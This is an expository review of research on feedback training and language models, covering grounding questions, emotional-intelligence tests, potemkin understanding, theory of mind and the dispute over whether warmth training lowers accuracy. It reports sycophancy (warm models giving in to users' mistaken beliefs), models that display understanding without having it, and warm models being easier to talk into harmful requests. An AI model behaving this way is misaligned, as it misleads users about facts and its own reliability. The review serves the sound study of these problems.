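Linguists use the term *grounding acts* for the moves speakers make to check that they understand each other. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues measured three of them in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). A clarifying question asks what the other person meant ("By 'this morning', do you mean since midnight?"). A follow-up question asks for more information ("Have you taken anything else today?"). An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals that the listener has understood and is ready to go on.

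The researchers took 100 conversations between people from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and persuasion to give to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and generated messages. The table gives the share of turns containing each act, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

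| Setting | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. Part of that gap arises because Shaikh and colleagues counted an acknowledgement only if it was the whole message, so "I understand" followed by three tips didn't count. The figures for questions don't have this problem, and in the English lessons the model asked about as many follow-up questions as the teachers did.

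Asking often is not the same as asking at the right time. To measure timing, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of turns on which the person and the model agree about whether to use an act, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each uses it. In emotional support, people asked a follow-up question on 27.9% of turns and GPT-3.5 on 10.8%, so they would agree on about 67% of turns by chance. The reported κ of 0.12 implies that they agreed on about 71%, which is barely better. People sometimes disagree about when to ask too, and κ averaged about 0.375 when the researchers compared people with each other on the same conversations.

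Shaikh and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), saving ten versions during each stage to track how it changed. More SFT had no clear effect on how well the timing of the model's grounding acts matched people's. More DPO made the match worse for all three acts, with correlations between training steps and κ of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

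After DPO, follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations fell from 20.0% of turns to 16.0%, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. Clarifying questions stayed below 1%. The margins of error are wide enough that neither change is certain. Still, if feedback training teaches models to seem understanding rather than to understand, we would expect roughly this pattern, with more acknowledgements such as "I see", which display understanding, and fewer questions, which are a way to gain it.

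The preferences in that experiment were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence about human preferences. To test the effect of human feedback, the researchers used a public set of Llama 7B models that other developers had trained on human feedback data, including HH-RLHF. The rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7.0% after training with proximal policy optimisation and by 12.1% after DPO. Agreement with people on when to use these acts fell much further, by 39.0% and 42.5%. This is the best evidence in this area that feedback training itself weakens a habit that understanding depends on, although the models are small and several years old.

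The comparisons may explain this. In the synthetic preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Someone who judges a single reply sees that a question delays the answer, but never sees the better answer it would have led to.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't fix this. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, its follow-ups in emotional support conversations rose to 42.3% of turns, one and a half times the human rate. Its timing remained poor, and for clarifying questions it was slightly worse than chance. Developers can also reward useful questions during training, which gives a model a chance to learn when to ask.

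### Emotional-intelligence tests

A model that asks few questions might still know a great deal about how people feel. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one item, an employee's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the test-taker picks what the employee most likely feels from a list that includes relief and regret. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts to cry ten minutes before your meeting, and the five possible responses range from cancelling the meeting to suggesting that you talk later in the week.

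Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. The models scored higher on every test, by 18 to 30 percentage points.

The models may have seen the answers already, since the items of three of the tests are available online. This is hard to rule out, but published items are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models' lead was 30 points on a test of regulating one's own emotions whose items are under copyright. Models also tended to fail on the same items as people. Across the 105 items Schlegel and colleagues compared, the share of models that got an item right correlated at 0.46 with the share of people who did.

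ChatGPT-4 could also write such tests. Raters found that 88% of its scenarios had no close counterpart among the originals, and 467 people who took old and new versions averaged 62% on the old and 63% on the new. Some individual tests differed more in difficulty: one of ChatGPT-4's was much easier than the original (93% against 69%) and another was much harder (47% against 68%). Still, inventing a situation in which a particular reaction is the sensible one takes more than recalling a definition, so this is some evidence that the model can apply what it knows.

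These results make it hard to argue that a model's sympathetic language has no understanding behind it. Schlegel and colleagues limit the claim to cognitive empathy, meaning accurate reasoning about emotions, and say the results do not address whether AI can simulate feeling with someone. The results are also limited in practice because in the tests the model is given a tidy description of everything relevant and a list of options. The person with flu supplies neither and doesn't know which facts matter. The correct answers also come from psychological theory and expert opinion, which a model has read about at length, so a high score partly measures agreement with textbooks.

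The study didn't include any model at an earlier stage of training, so the high scores aren't evidence that feedback training taught models about emotions or did any damage.

### Explaining a concept and using it

The evidence against understanding comes largely from tasks in which a model states something correctly and then fails to act on it. Mancoridis and colleagues formally define their argument about exams, which rests on people misunderstanding things in a limited number of ways.

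Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as every text that might or might not be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns each string a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually hold, including their mistaken ones. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S with the following property:

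if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

So a person who gets every keystone question right must have the concept. But the guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. If a model's interpretation lies outside that set, it can agree with f* on the whole keystone and still be wrong on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages.

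To find out how common it is, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used each concept's definition as its keystone. Seven models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit a text to fit or not fit the concept. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

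The first figure is twice the models' actual error rate, which was about 27%. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no classifications right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 represent chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three figures and gets about 20% for generating and editing. That seems to be a mistake, because Mancoridis and colleagues describe only the classification scores as scaled.

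The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions they can't use, yet the whole argument assumes that a person who defines a concept correctly understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by running a simulation in which they credited a model with a concept only if it also classified several examples correctly. Its performance on further examples improved only modestly. But they didn't give the tasks to people. They offer examples of failures that no person who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than a human score. The post's author doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time, which is probably right but is a guess.

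A further experiment checked models against their own answers, so it needed no human comparison. The researchers asked a model to produce an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result fitted the concept. With the doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in under 2%. DeepSeek-R1 also did better than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that some of the incoherence came from answering too fast.

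Reasoning models did no better on a broader version of the test, in which a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. One Claude model correctly identified second cousins, wrote a new question whose answer was third cousins, and then rejected that answer. The models disagreed with their own answers about 31% of the time overall. The reasoning model o3-mini did so about 33% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3.

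Whatever the right rate is, the study gives no reason to attribute it to feedback training, because it tested models only after their training was complete. After pretraining alone, a model could define a slant rhyme well but apply the definition poorly, because text contains many definitions and models read words in fragments that don't follow their sound. Feedback training may still matter if annotators reward clear definitions and rarely test whether the model can use them, but showing that would require running the same test before and after feedback training.

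### Knowing what someone else doesn't know

For an assistant, the failure that matters most is misunderstanding the user. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested for this kind of failure with 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions. Here, they are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

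A language model wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human annotators approved, about a third. They tested 21 models in all, adding newer ones as they revised the paper.

| Model | Knows what the person knows | Predicts what they will do | Judges what they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
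| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Almost every time, the models correctly answered that Mary couldn't know about the mould, but many then judged her wrong to buy the crisps. GPT-4o scored 15%, far below what guessing would give, because it judged Mary by the facts in the story instead of the facts available to her. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same answer when told to think step by step, and its reasoning never mentioned that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

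Perhaps the models took "reasonable" to mean "a good idea", and buying mouldy crisps is not a good idea. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three strong models, and none scored above 30%. They also report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently.

Reminders worked much better. When the prompt included the model's own answer about what Mary knew, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judging it. GPT-4o improved less, reaching 83% and 42%. With both the reminder and a tailored instruction to reason, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97% across the questions. The model evidently had what it needed to answer but didn't use it without help. This is arguably a more hopeful problem than ignorance, but users can't be expected to supply the reminder, as the person with flu would have to do by telling the model that they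 don't know what is in the drink.

GPT-5 is the newest model in the table, and OpenAI has since replaced it, so current models may do better. The gap also varies by benchmark. Even within *SimpleToM*, models predicted behaviour far better in stories about healthcare products than in most others. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert to health and drugs.

The study touches on training only in that suggestion, which the researchers didn't test. Anyone could test it directly by giving the same stories to versions of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 from before and after preference training. If the models were just as accurate about what Mary knows after training but made fewer correct judgements, feedback training would be widening the gap. If neither changed, the gap would have some other origin, and annotators would at most be failing to close it.

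## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

A sympathetic tone could be one reason a model gives a wrong answer when it is capable of giving the right one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this by training five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more mistakes, especially when users were sad or had their facts wrong.

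The study used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not feedback training, so it can show whether making a model warmer reduces its accuracy, but not whether training for approval does. Its results still matter here if raters push models toward warmth. The five models were also finished assistants whose earlier training may have linked warmth with giving in to users. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects is largely absent before post-training.

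### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues call a reply warm if it leads users to infer good intentions. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the voice of a close and supportive friend without changing the facts, and they checked a sample of 50. They then trained Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

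To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used a score based on how natural a text sounds coming from different speakers. In simplified form, the warmth of a text t is

log P(t | "My friend said") − log P(t | "The stranger said")

where GPT-2, a small older model, supplies the probabilities. This score has since turned out to be a poor guide to empathy, because it rates "OK." above a long and sympathetic reply. But people also rated the trained models' replies as warmer than the originals', so the training evidently worked.

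The models then answered questions from four collections: TriviaQA (general facts), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set of 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative). GPT-4o marked their free-form answers leniently, counting an answer as correct if any part of it agreed with the right answer.

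Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In one of these errors, a user asked the warm GPT-4o which war without American involvement had caused the most casualties. The model said how special it was that the user felt comfortable sharing, then named the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

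To estimate the overall effect, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · warm + terms for the task and the model

Here p is the probability of a wrong answer, and "warm" is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original model. The estimate of β₁ was 0.427, so warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by e^0.427 ≈ 1.53. A model that got 20% of questions wrong would then get about 28% wrong, and one that got 4% wrong would get about 6% wrong. Across all models and tasks, the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

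Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence or two about the user to each question. When the user sounded sad ("Nothing seems to be going right"), the accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and the warm models made 11 points more errors. Across the same range of messages, they made 7.6 points more errors even when the user suggested nothing. The wrong suggestion therefore widened the gap by about 3.4 points, so most of the gap was not additional sycophancy.

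The warm models got worse only at some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model stayed within three points of its original score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only Llama-8B fell substantially, by 8.6 points. A developer who relied on these two tests would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

### From 7 points to "10 to 30"

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, and doesn't explain how this relates to the 7.43-point average. None of the four tasks had an average increase as large as 10 points. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives results for each model that help explain the difference. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four tasks.

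| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

The range of 10 to 30 points seems to describe the worse combinations of model and message. Only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points on plain questions. Qwen-32B lost close to 30, but only when the user was both sad and mistaken. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five to begin with, lost about 7 points in that condition. Sadness widened the gap for three models and narrowed it for the other two, a variation that the average doesn't show.

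In their press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) added to the confusion by writing that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". That is different from a rise in percentage points. If the error rate rises from 20% to 28%, it goes up by 8 percentage points, but the chatbot makes 40% more mistakes. By this relative measure, the average increase across the tasks was 60%.

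It is unknown how often users meet the worst case. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be fairly rare. But the person with flu sent one, and medical worries are an obvious reason to send them.

### Cold replies and original replies

A model trained to be warm can lose accuracy because of the warmth or because any further training disturbs what it had learned. To separate these causes, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The researchers concluded that warmth probably caused the warm models' loss of accuracy, though their press release omitted that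 qualification.

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argued that the study needed a different control, a model trained on the original replies with no change of tone. They drew 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained two versions of each of three models with about eight billion parameters, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. The table shows each version's change in score, in points, with the version trained on the original replies first.

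| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |

Training on the original replies often lowered scores at least as much as training on warm ones. Averaged over the nine results for TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the control, trained on the original replies, lost 6.3 points and the warm version lost 5.9. On the ten of Shi and colleagues' eleven benchmarks that did not measure empathy, the warm version beat the control in 16 of 30 comparisons, lost in 11 and tied in 3. But the warm version of Llama scored below its control on six of the ten, and warm training lowered TriviaQA scores more than control training did in both Llama and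 Qwen.

Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training material and the tasks it then faces. The training conversations were long exchanges with a chatbot, while most of the tests were single factual or reasoning questions.

Each study divides the loss from warm training in the same way:

warm − original = (control − original) + (warm − control)

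For Qwen-32B on plain questions, the *Nature* figures show a total change in accuracy of roughly −9.7. The control accounts for −1.2 of this, leaving −8.5, so nearly all of the loss appears to come from warmth. For the nine results in the later study, the total change is −5.9 and the control's is −6.3, a difference of +0.4, so none of the loss appears to come from warmth. But the two studies use different controls, and their experiments differ in several other ways that could produce this disagreement.

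GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies in the *Nature* study. The earlier version of the paper suggests that it made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, which were themselves rewrites. The control in the later study instead imitated replies ChatGPT had given users by 2023. If those replies were less careful than what a newer model would write, imitating them could make the newer model worse, whatever its tone. This might explain why DeepSeek-R1, which normally reasons at length before it answers, fell from 82% to 55% in mathematics.

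Cold rewriting may also have improved accuracy. Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose by 7 points after cold training. Such a gain could have hidden a loss caused by the conversations themselves. If so, comparing warm models with cold ones would exaggerate the harm from warmth.

Heavier training gives a model more opportunity to forget, and Shi and colleagues trained their models more heavily than those in the earlier *Nature* study. Their models went through 15,870 conversations once, while those in the *Nature* study went through 1,617 conversations twice, which is about a fifth as much material. Their learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the model, was also twice that of the open models in the *Nature* study.

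Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both studies trained, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't make a cold version of it. Their controls were all larger models, which may be less prone to forgetting. They also didn't make a cold version of Mistral-Small, which accounts for nearly half of the average loss on plain questions. For GPT-4o, they used a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm training because cold training was less stable.

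The *Nature* study marked free answers, while Shi and colleagues turned TruthfulQA and MedQA into multiple-choice tests. They also required an exact match on TriviaQA, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. A multiple-choice test can miss a model that picks the right option but softens the answer in conversation. It can also penalise a chatty model for ignoring the required format. The warm models in the *Nature* study mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions while getting worse at free answers, so Shi and colleagues' later tests may have been poorly suited to detecting the disputed loss of accuracy.

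Most importantly, Shi and colleagues didn't test the model trained on original replies with sad or mistaken users, where the *Nature* study had found its largest effects. The cold control did cover those cases. When the user was both sad and wrong, Qwen-32B lost 27.5 points after warm training and 0.2 after cold training. A general mismatch between conversations and tests seems unlikely to explain that contrast, since both versions learned from the same conversations.

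When a developer only instructs a model to be warm, the model doesn't learn from any new conversations, so this kind of distribution shift can't cause a loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user suggested a wrong answer, while Llama-70B's accuracy rose slightly in both cases.

Shi and colleagues' own results with instructions don't fit their title well. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B the warmth instructions from the *Nature* study, its score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. GPT-4o-mini fell from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA. Some of this decline may be due to the baseline instructions, which told the model to focus on accuracy, while the warm ones didn't mention it. However, Llama's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65% with the same warm instructions,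 perhaps because a detailed prompt helped a weak model organise its work.

The two studies are therefore largely compatible. Shi and colleagues show that fine-tuning on old chatbot conversations can damage a small model whatever the tone, and some of the 7.43-point average may well be damage of this kind, but they don't show that warmth is harmless. Training the five *Nature* models on the original replies and testing them with the same sad and mistaken users would largely settle the question. Ibrahim and colleagues do not appear to have responded publicly to the challenge.

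### Fitting the tone to the task

A model might learn to vary its tone with the situation. Shi and colleagues tried this with a third version of their training data, which used a direct tone for factual and technical questions, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medical and other high-stakes topics, and a warm one for emotional support.

They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, and GPT-4o wrote all the replies. One version was warm throughout, and the other matched the tone to the type of question. Most of the earlier damage disappeared even in the version that was warm throughout. Llama lost 1 point in mathematics and none on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. This supports the idea that the older conversations caused much of the damage.

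However, the smaller set included training questions from several of the test collections, among them GSM8K and MedQA, so the models were partly trained on the kinds of questions used to test them. That can't explain why accuracy on TriviaQA held up, because the set included no TriviaQA questions. This experiment also had no version with an unchanged tone, the control that Shi and colleagues had found missing from the *Nature* study.

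Matching the tone helped most with MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with the beliefs it states when asked neutrally. After uniformly warm training, the score fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek-R1. With matched tones, it fell by 8 in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek-R1 and rose by 20 in Qwen. Both versions answered the same prompts, so the choice of conversations can't explain the lower scores after uniformly warm training. But a lower MASK score may not mean that a model was swayed by anyone's feelings. One of the prompts asks for a persuasive article arguing that NASA faked the moon landing, and a model that writes one may just be following instructions.

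The matched tones had drawbacks too. Llama's score for writing code fell by 11 points, and in all three models the uniformly warm version did at least as well as the matched version on TruthfulQA and MedQA. Matching also didn't reliably make the models more empathetic. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rated replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 improved by 0.1 or less and Qwen got worse.

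Shi and colleagues put sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after 1,664 test questions to see how emotional language affected accuracy. They tested the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 and the versions trained on the smaller set. Emotional sentences lowered accuracy on a test of medical reasoning in five of the six models. The original Llama fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The warm versions fell by only 4 to 5 points.

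This is a different failure from the one in the *Nature* study. A model that reads "I'm scared" and recommends a helpline has responded to the emotion but not to the question about paracetamol. Warm training also didn't make these models unusually sensitive to emotion, contrary to what the *Nature* results would suggest. However, the emotional sentences contained no false beliefs, so the experiment didn't test the combination of emotion and false belief that did the most harm in the *Nature* study.

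Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied safety rather than accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but in Cheung and Yang's tests, ordinary warmth training made two of four models easier to talk into complying with such requests. They then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were blunt and disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm but calmed things down. After training on these conversations, all four models were both safer and warmer than the originals.

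Rewriting only the users' side also made the models safer, but they lost the added warmth. The models apparently needed examples in which an assistant is kind to someone without going along with them. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the effect on accuracy depended on how often the model already gave kind corrections. Cheung and Yang chose disagreeable users after a pilot on one of the four models, using one of the same safety tests, so the results for the other three are better evidence. General knowledge declined modestly in all four models.

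### Rewarding empathy directly

All of these experiments used imitation or instructions. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues report an experiment that is closer to feedback training. They used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for empathy, training it on 3,000 messages from people describing emotional situations. For each message, the model wrote a short analysis of the user's situation and feelings, and then a reply.

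The scores came from another language model, GLM-4-9B-chat, working from written instructions. People did not rate the replies, and the judge had no special training in recognising empathy. It gave three scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled. The first, s₁, was for how well the analysis captured the user's point of view, s₂ was for how warmly and well the reply expressed itself, and s₃ was for whether it met the user's unspoken need. The empathy reward was their harmonic mean:

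H = 3 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + 1/s₃)

A harmonic mean punishes a single weak score. Rescaled scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5, so a beautifully worded reply that misread the user would not do well. The full reward was

R = H + 0.5B − 0.001 · max(0, n − 768)

where n is the length in tokens and B is the same judge's rating of the reply's content, including its logic and accuracy. The last term penalised very long replies. This reward was more demanding than a thumbs-up, since it asked for a correct reading of the user and gave some credit for accuracy. But the judge had no reference answers, so it could reward only what looked accurate to it.

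After 500 training steps, the model's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. Its mathematics and TruthfulQA scores did not change, while its MedQA score rose by 2 points and its coding score by 4. Shi and colleagues conclude that rewarding empathy made the model more empathetic but somewhat worse at recalling facts and somewhat less honest about its beliefs.

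One would expect this pattern if rewarding a display of understanding weakened competence, but it comes from a single run of one small model. MASK has only 125 items, so a fall of 6 points is about seven or eight answers and could easily be chance. The fall on TriviaQA, which has 500 questions, is less likely to be chance, but some of it could come from changes in wording, because answers are scored by exact match. The CounselBench gain is also uncertain, because GPT-4o judged it and the test has only 100 different questions.

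The experiment also lacks a neutral control. Qwen was trained only on emotional conversations and then tested on trivia questions, the kind of mismatch Shi and colleagues blame for the losses in the *Nature* study. A second run on the same 3,000 messages, with a reward that ignored empathy, would show whether the empathy reward or the conversations weakened the model's recall.

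## Do people do better with the assistants they rate higher?

An assistant's mistakes do little harm to users who notice them or ignore the advice. To find out whether assistants mislead people, researchers need to record both what people thought of an assistant and how well they did with it.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the assistant was trained on human feedback, but they were judging its work rather than relying on it for their own tasks. Studies of people who do rely on assistants have mostly compared finished systems or prepared replies, so they can't show how much harm feedback training adds. But they can test an assumption behind feedback training, that approval is a good guide to what helps people.

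### Games, code and fact-checking

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a video game with computer partners. The player and partner each chased moving targets worth different numbers of points, and together they tried to get the highest possible team score. Everyone tried two of five partners and chose a favourite, once with few targets on the screen and once with many. The partners followed fixed rules and were not language models.

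The partner called Ignorant planned the best route for itself, without information about which target the human was after. Omit used the same planner but avoided any target the human was about to catch. When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant scored highest and teams with Omit came a close second, yet people chose Ignorant in only 20% of its pairings and Omit in 65%. When targets were plentiful, teams with Omit scored slightly higher, but not reliably so, and preferences were similar (23% for Ignorant and 62% for Omit).

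To find out what drove these choices, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind that underlies most reward models. Objective measures, such as each player's score and how often the partner stole a target, predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaire answers predicted 81 to 84%. Performance contributed little even to the 62%, since neither the human's score nor the partner's had a noteworthy effect. People preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce they also disliked having them stolen.

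One questionnaire item that predicted choices was "The bot understood my intentions". Participants had a basis for this impression, because Omit had access to the target the human had clicked and Ignorant didn't. Training a partner on these preferences would probably make it more considerate, with almost no loss in team performance.

Approval was a worse guide to performance in a study of programmers. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without a model and took an average of 400 seconds per task. The others had one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The table shows how three families of models changed the time per task, how often programmers accepted the suggested completions,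 and how helpful they found the models.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

A developer who chose between the two CodeLlama models by user approval would have picked the smaller one, which saved programmers no time. The programmers' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. In the autocomplete version, 54% of comments about the larger model were complaints that its suggestions missed the context, compared with 32% for the smaller model. In the chat version, the larger model took about 10 seconds to reply, compared with 5 for the smaller one. The delay annoyed people but didn't significantly affect their performance.

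Each model had only about 25 to 35 users, and the 64-second saving could be due to chance (p = 0.12), as could the difference in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlama models. The chat version gives stronger evidence that the larger model was more useful, since its users finished tasks 22.8% faster than users of the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 38.7%). No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

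In a fact-checking study, *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims, such as whether the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles. After giving a first answer to a claim, participants could ask for advice and then change their answers. The researchers had written the advice by hand in eight styles, using each style for a different five claims, and participants ranked the styles at the end.

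People preferred a style of advice called Alternative Framing to all the others. It gave relevant facts along with distracting context, and accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 22 points, and a style called Oracle, which just stated the key fact, also produced a significant gain. People ranked both in the middle. Even advice containing deliberate absurdities, such as noble gases being "generous", raised accuracy by 18 points, perhaps because it made people wary.

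A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and five claims are too few to judge a style. Some styles may have looked useful because their claims were easier to settle. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory. Still, one result is worrying: people's confidence rose after advice in every style, including Socratic questions, which did not improve accuracy.

### How confident readers should be

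A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and on multiple-choice questions these probabilities are a fairly good guide to how often the model is right. Users normally see only the text, not these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's uncertainty users pick up from the text.

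The *calibration gap* is the difference between readers' confidence in an answer and the model's. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well readers and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five of its answers an 80% chance of being right, and four are right. It gives the other five a 40% chance, and two are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy and is lower for the answers more likely to be wrong. A reader who gives every answer a 90% chance is overconfident by 30 points on average. Lowering every estimate to 60% would correct the average, but the reader still couldn't tell which answers to check.

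In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, along with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They tended to overestimate it. In the second, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, both gaps narrowed.

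The researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. The same trust would be less misplaced on easier questions. But people often ask an assistant questions they can't judge, and they can't tell which ones are hard.

The remedy also conflicts with what raters like. An explanation that matches a doubtful answer has to express doubt, and Zhou and colleagues found that raters tend to give lower ratings to hedged answers.

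### Medical decisions

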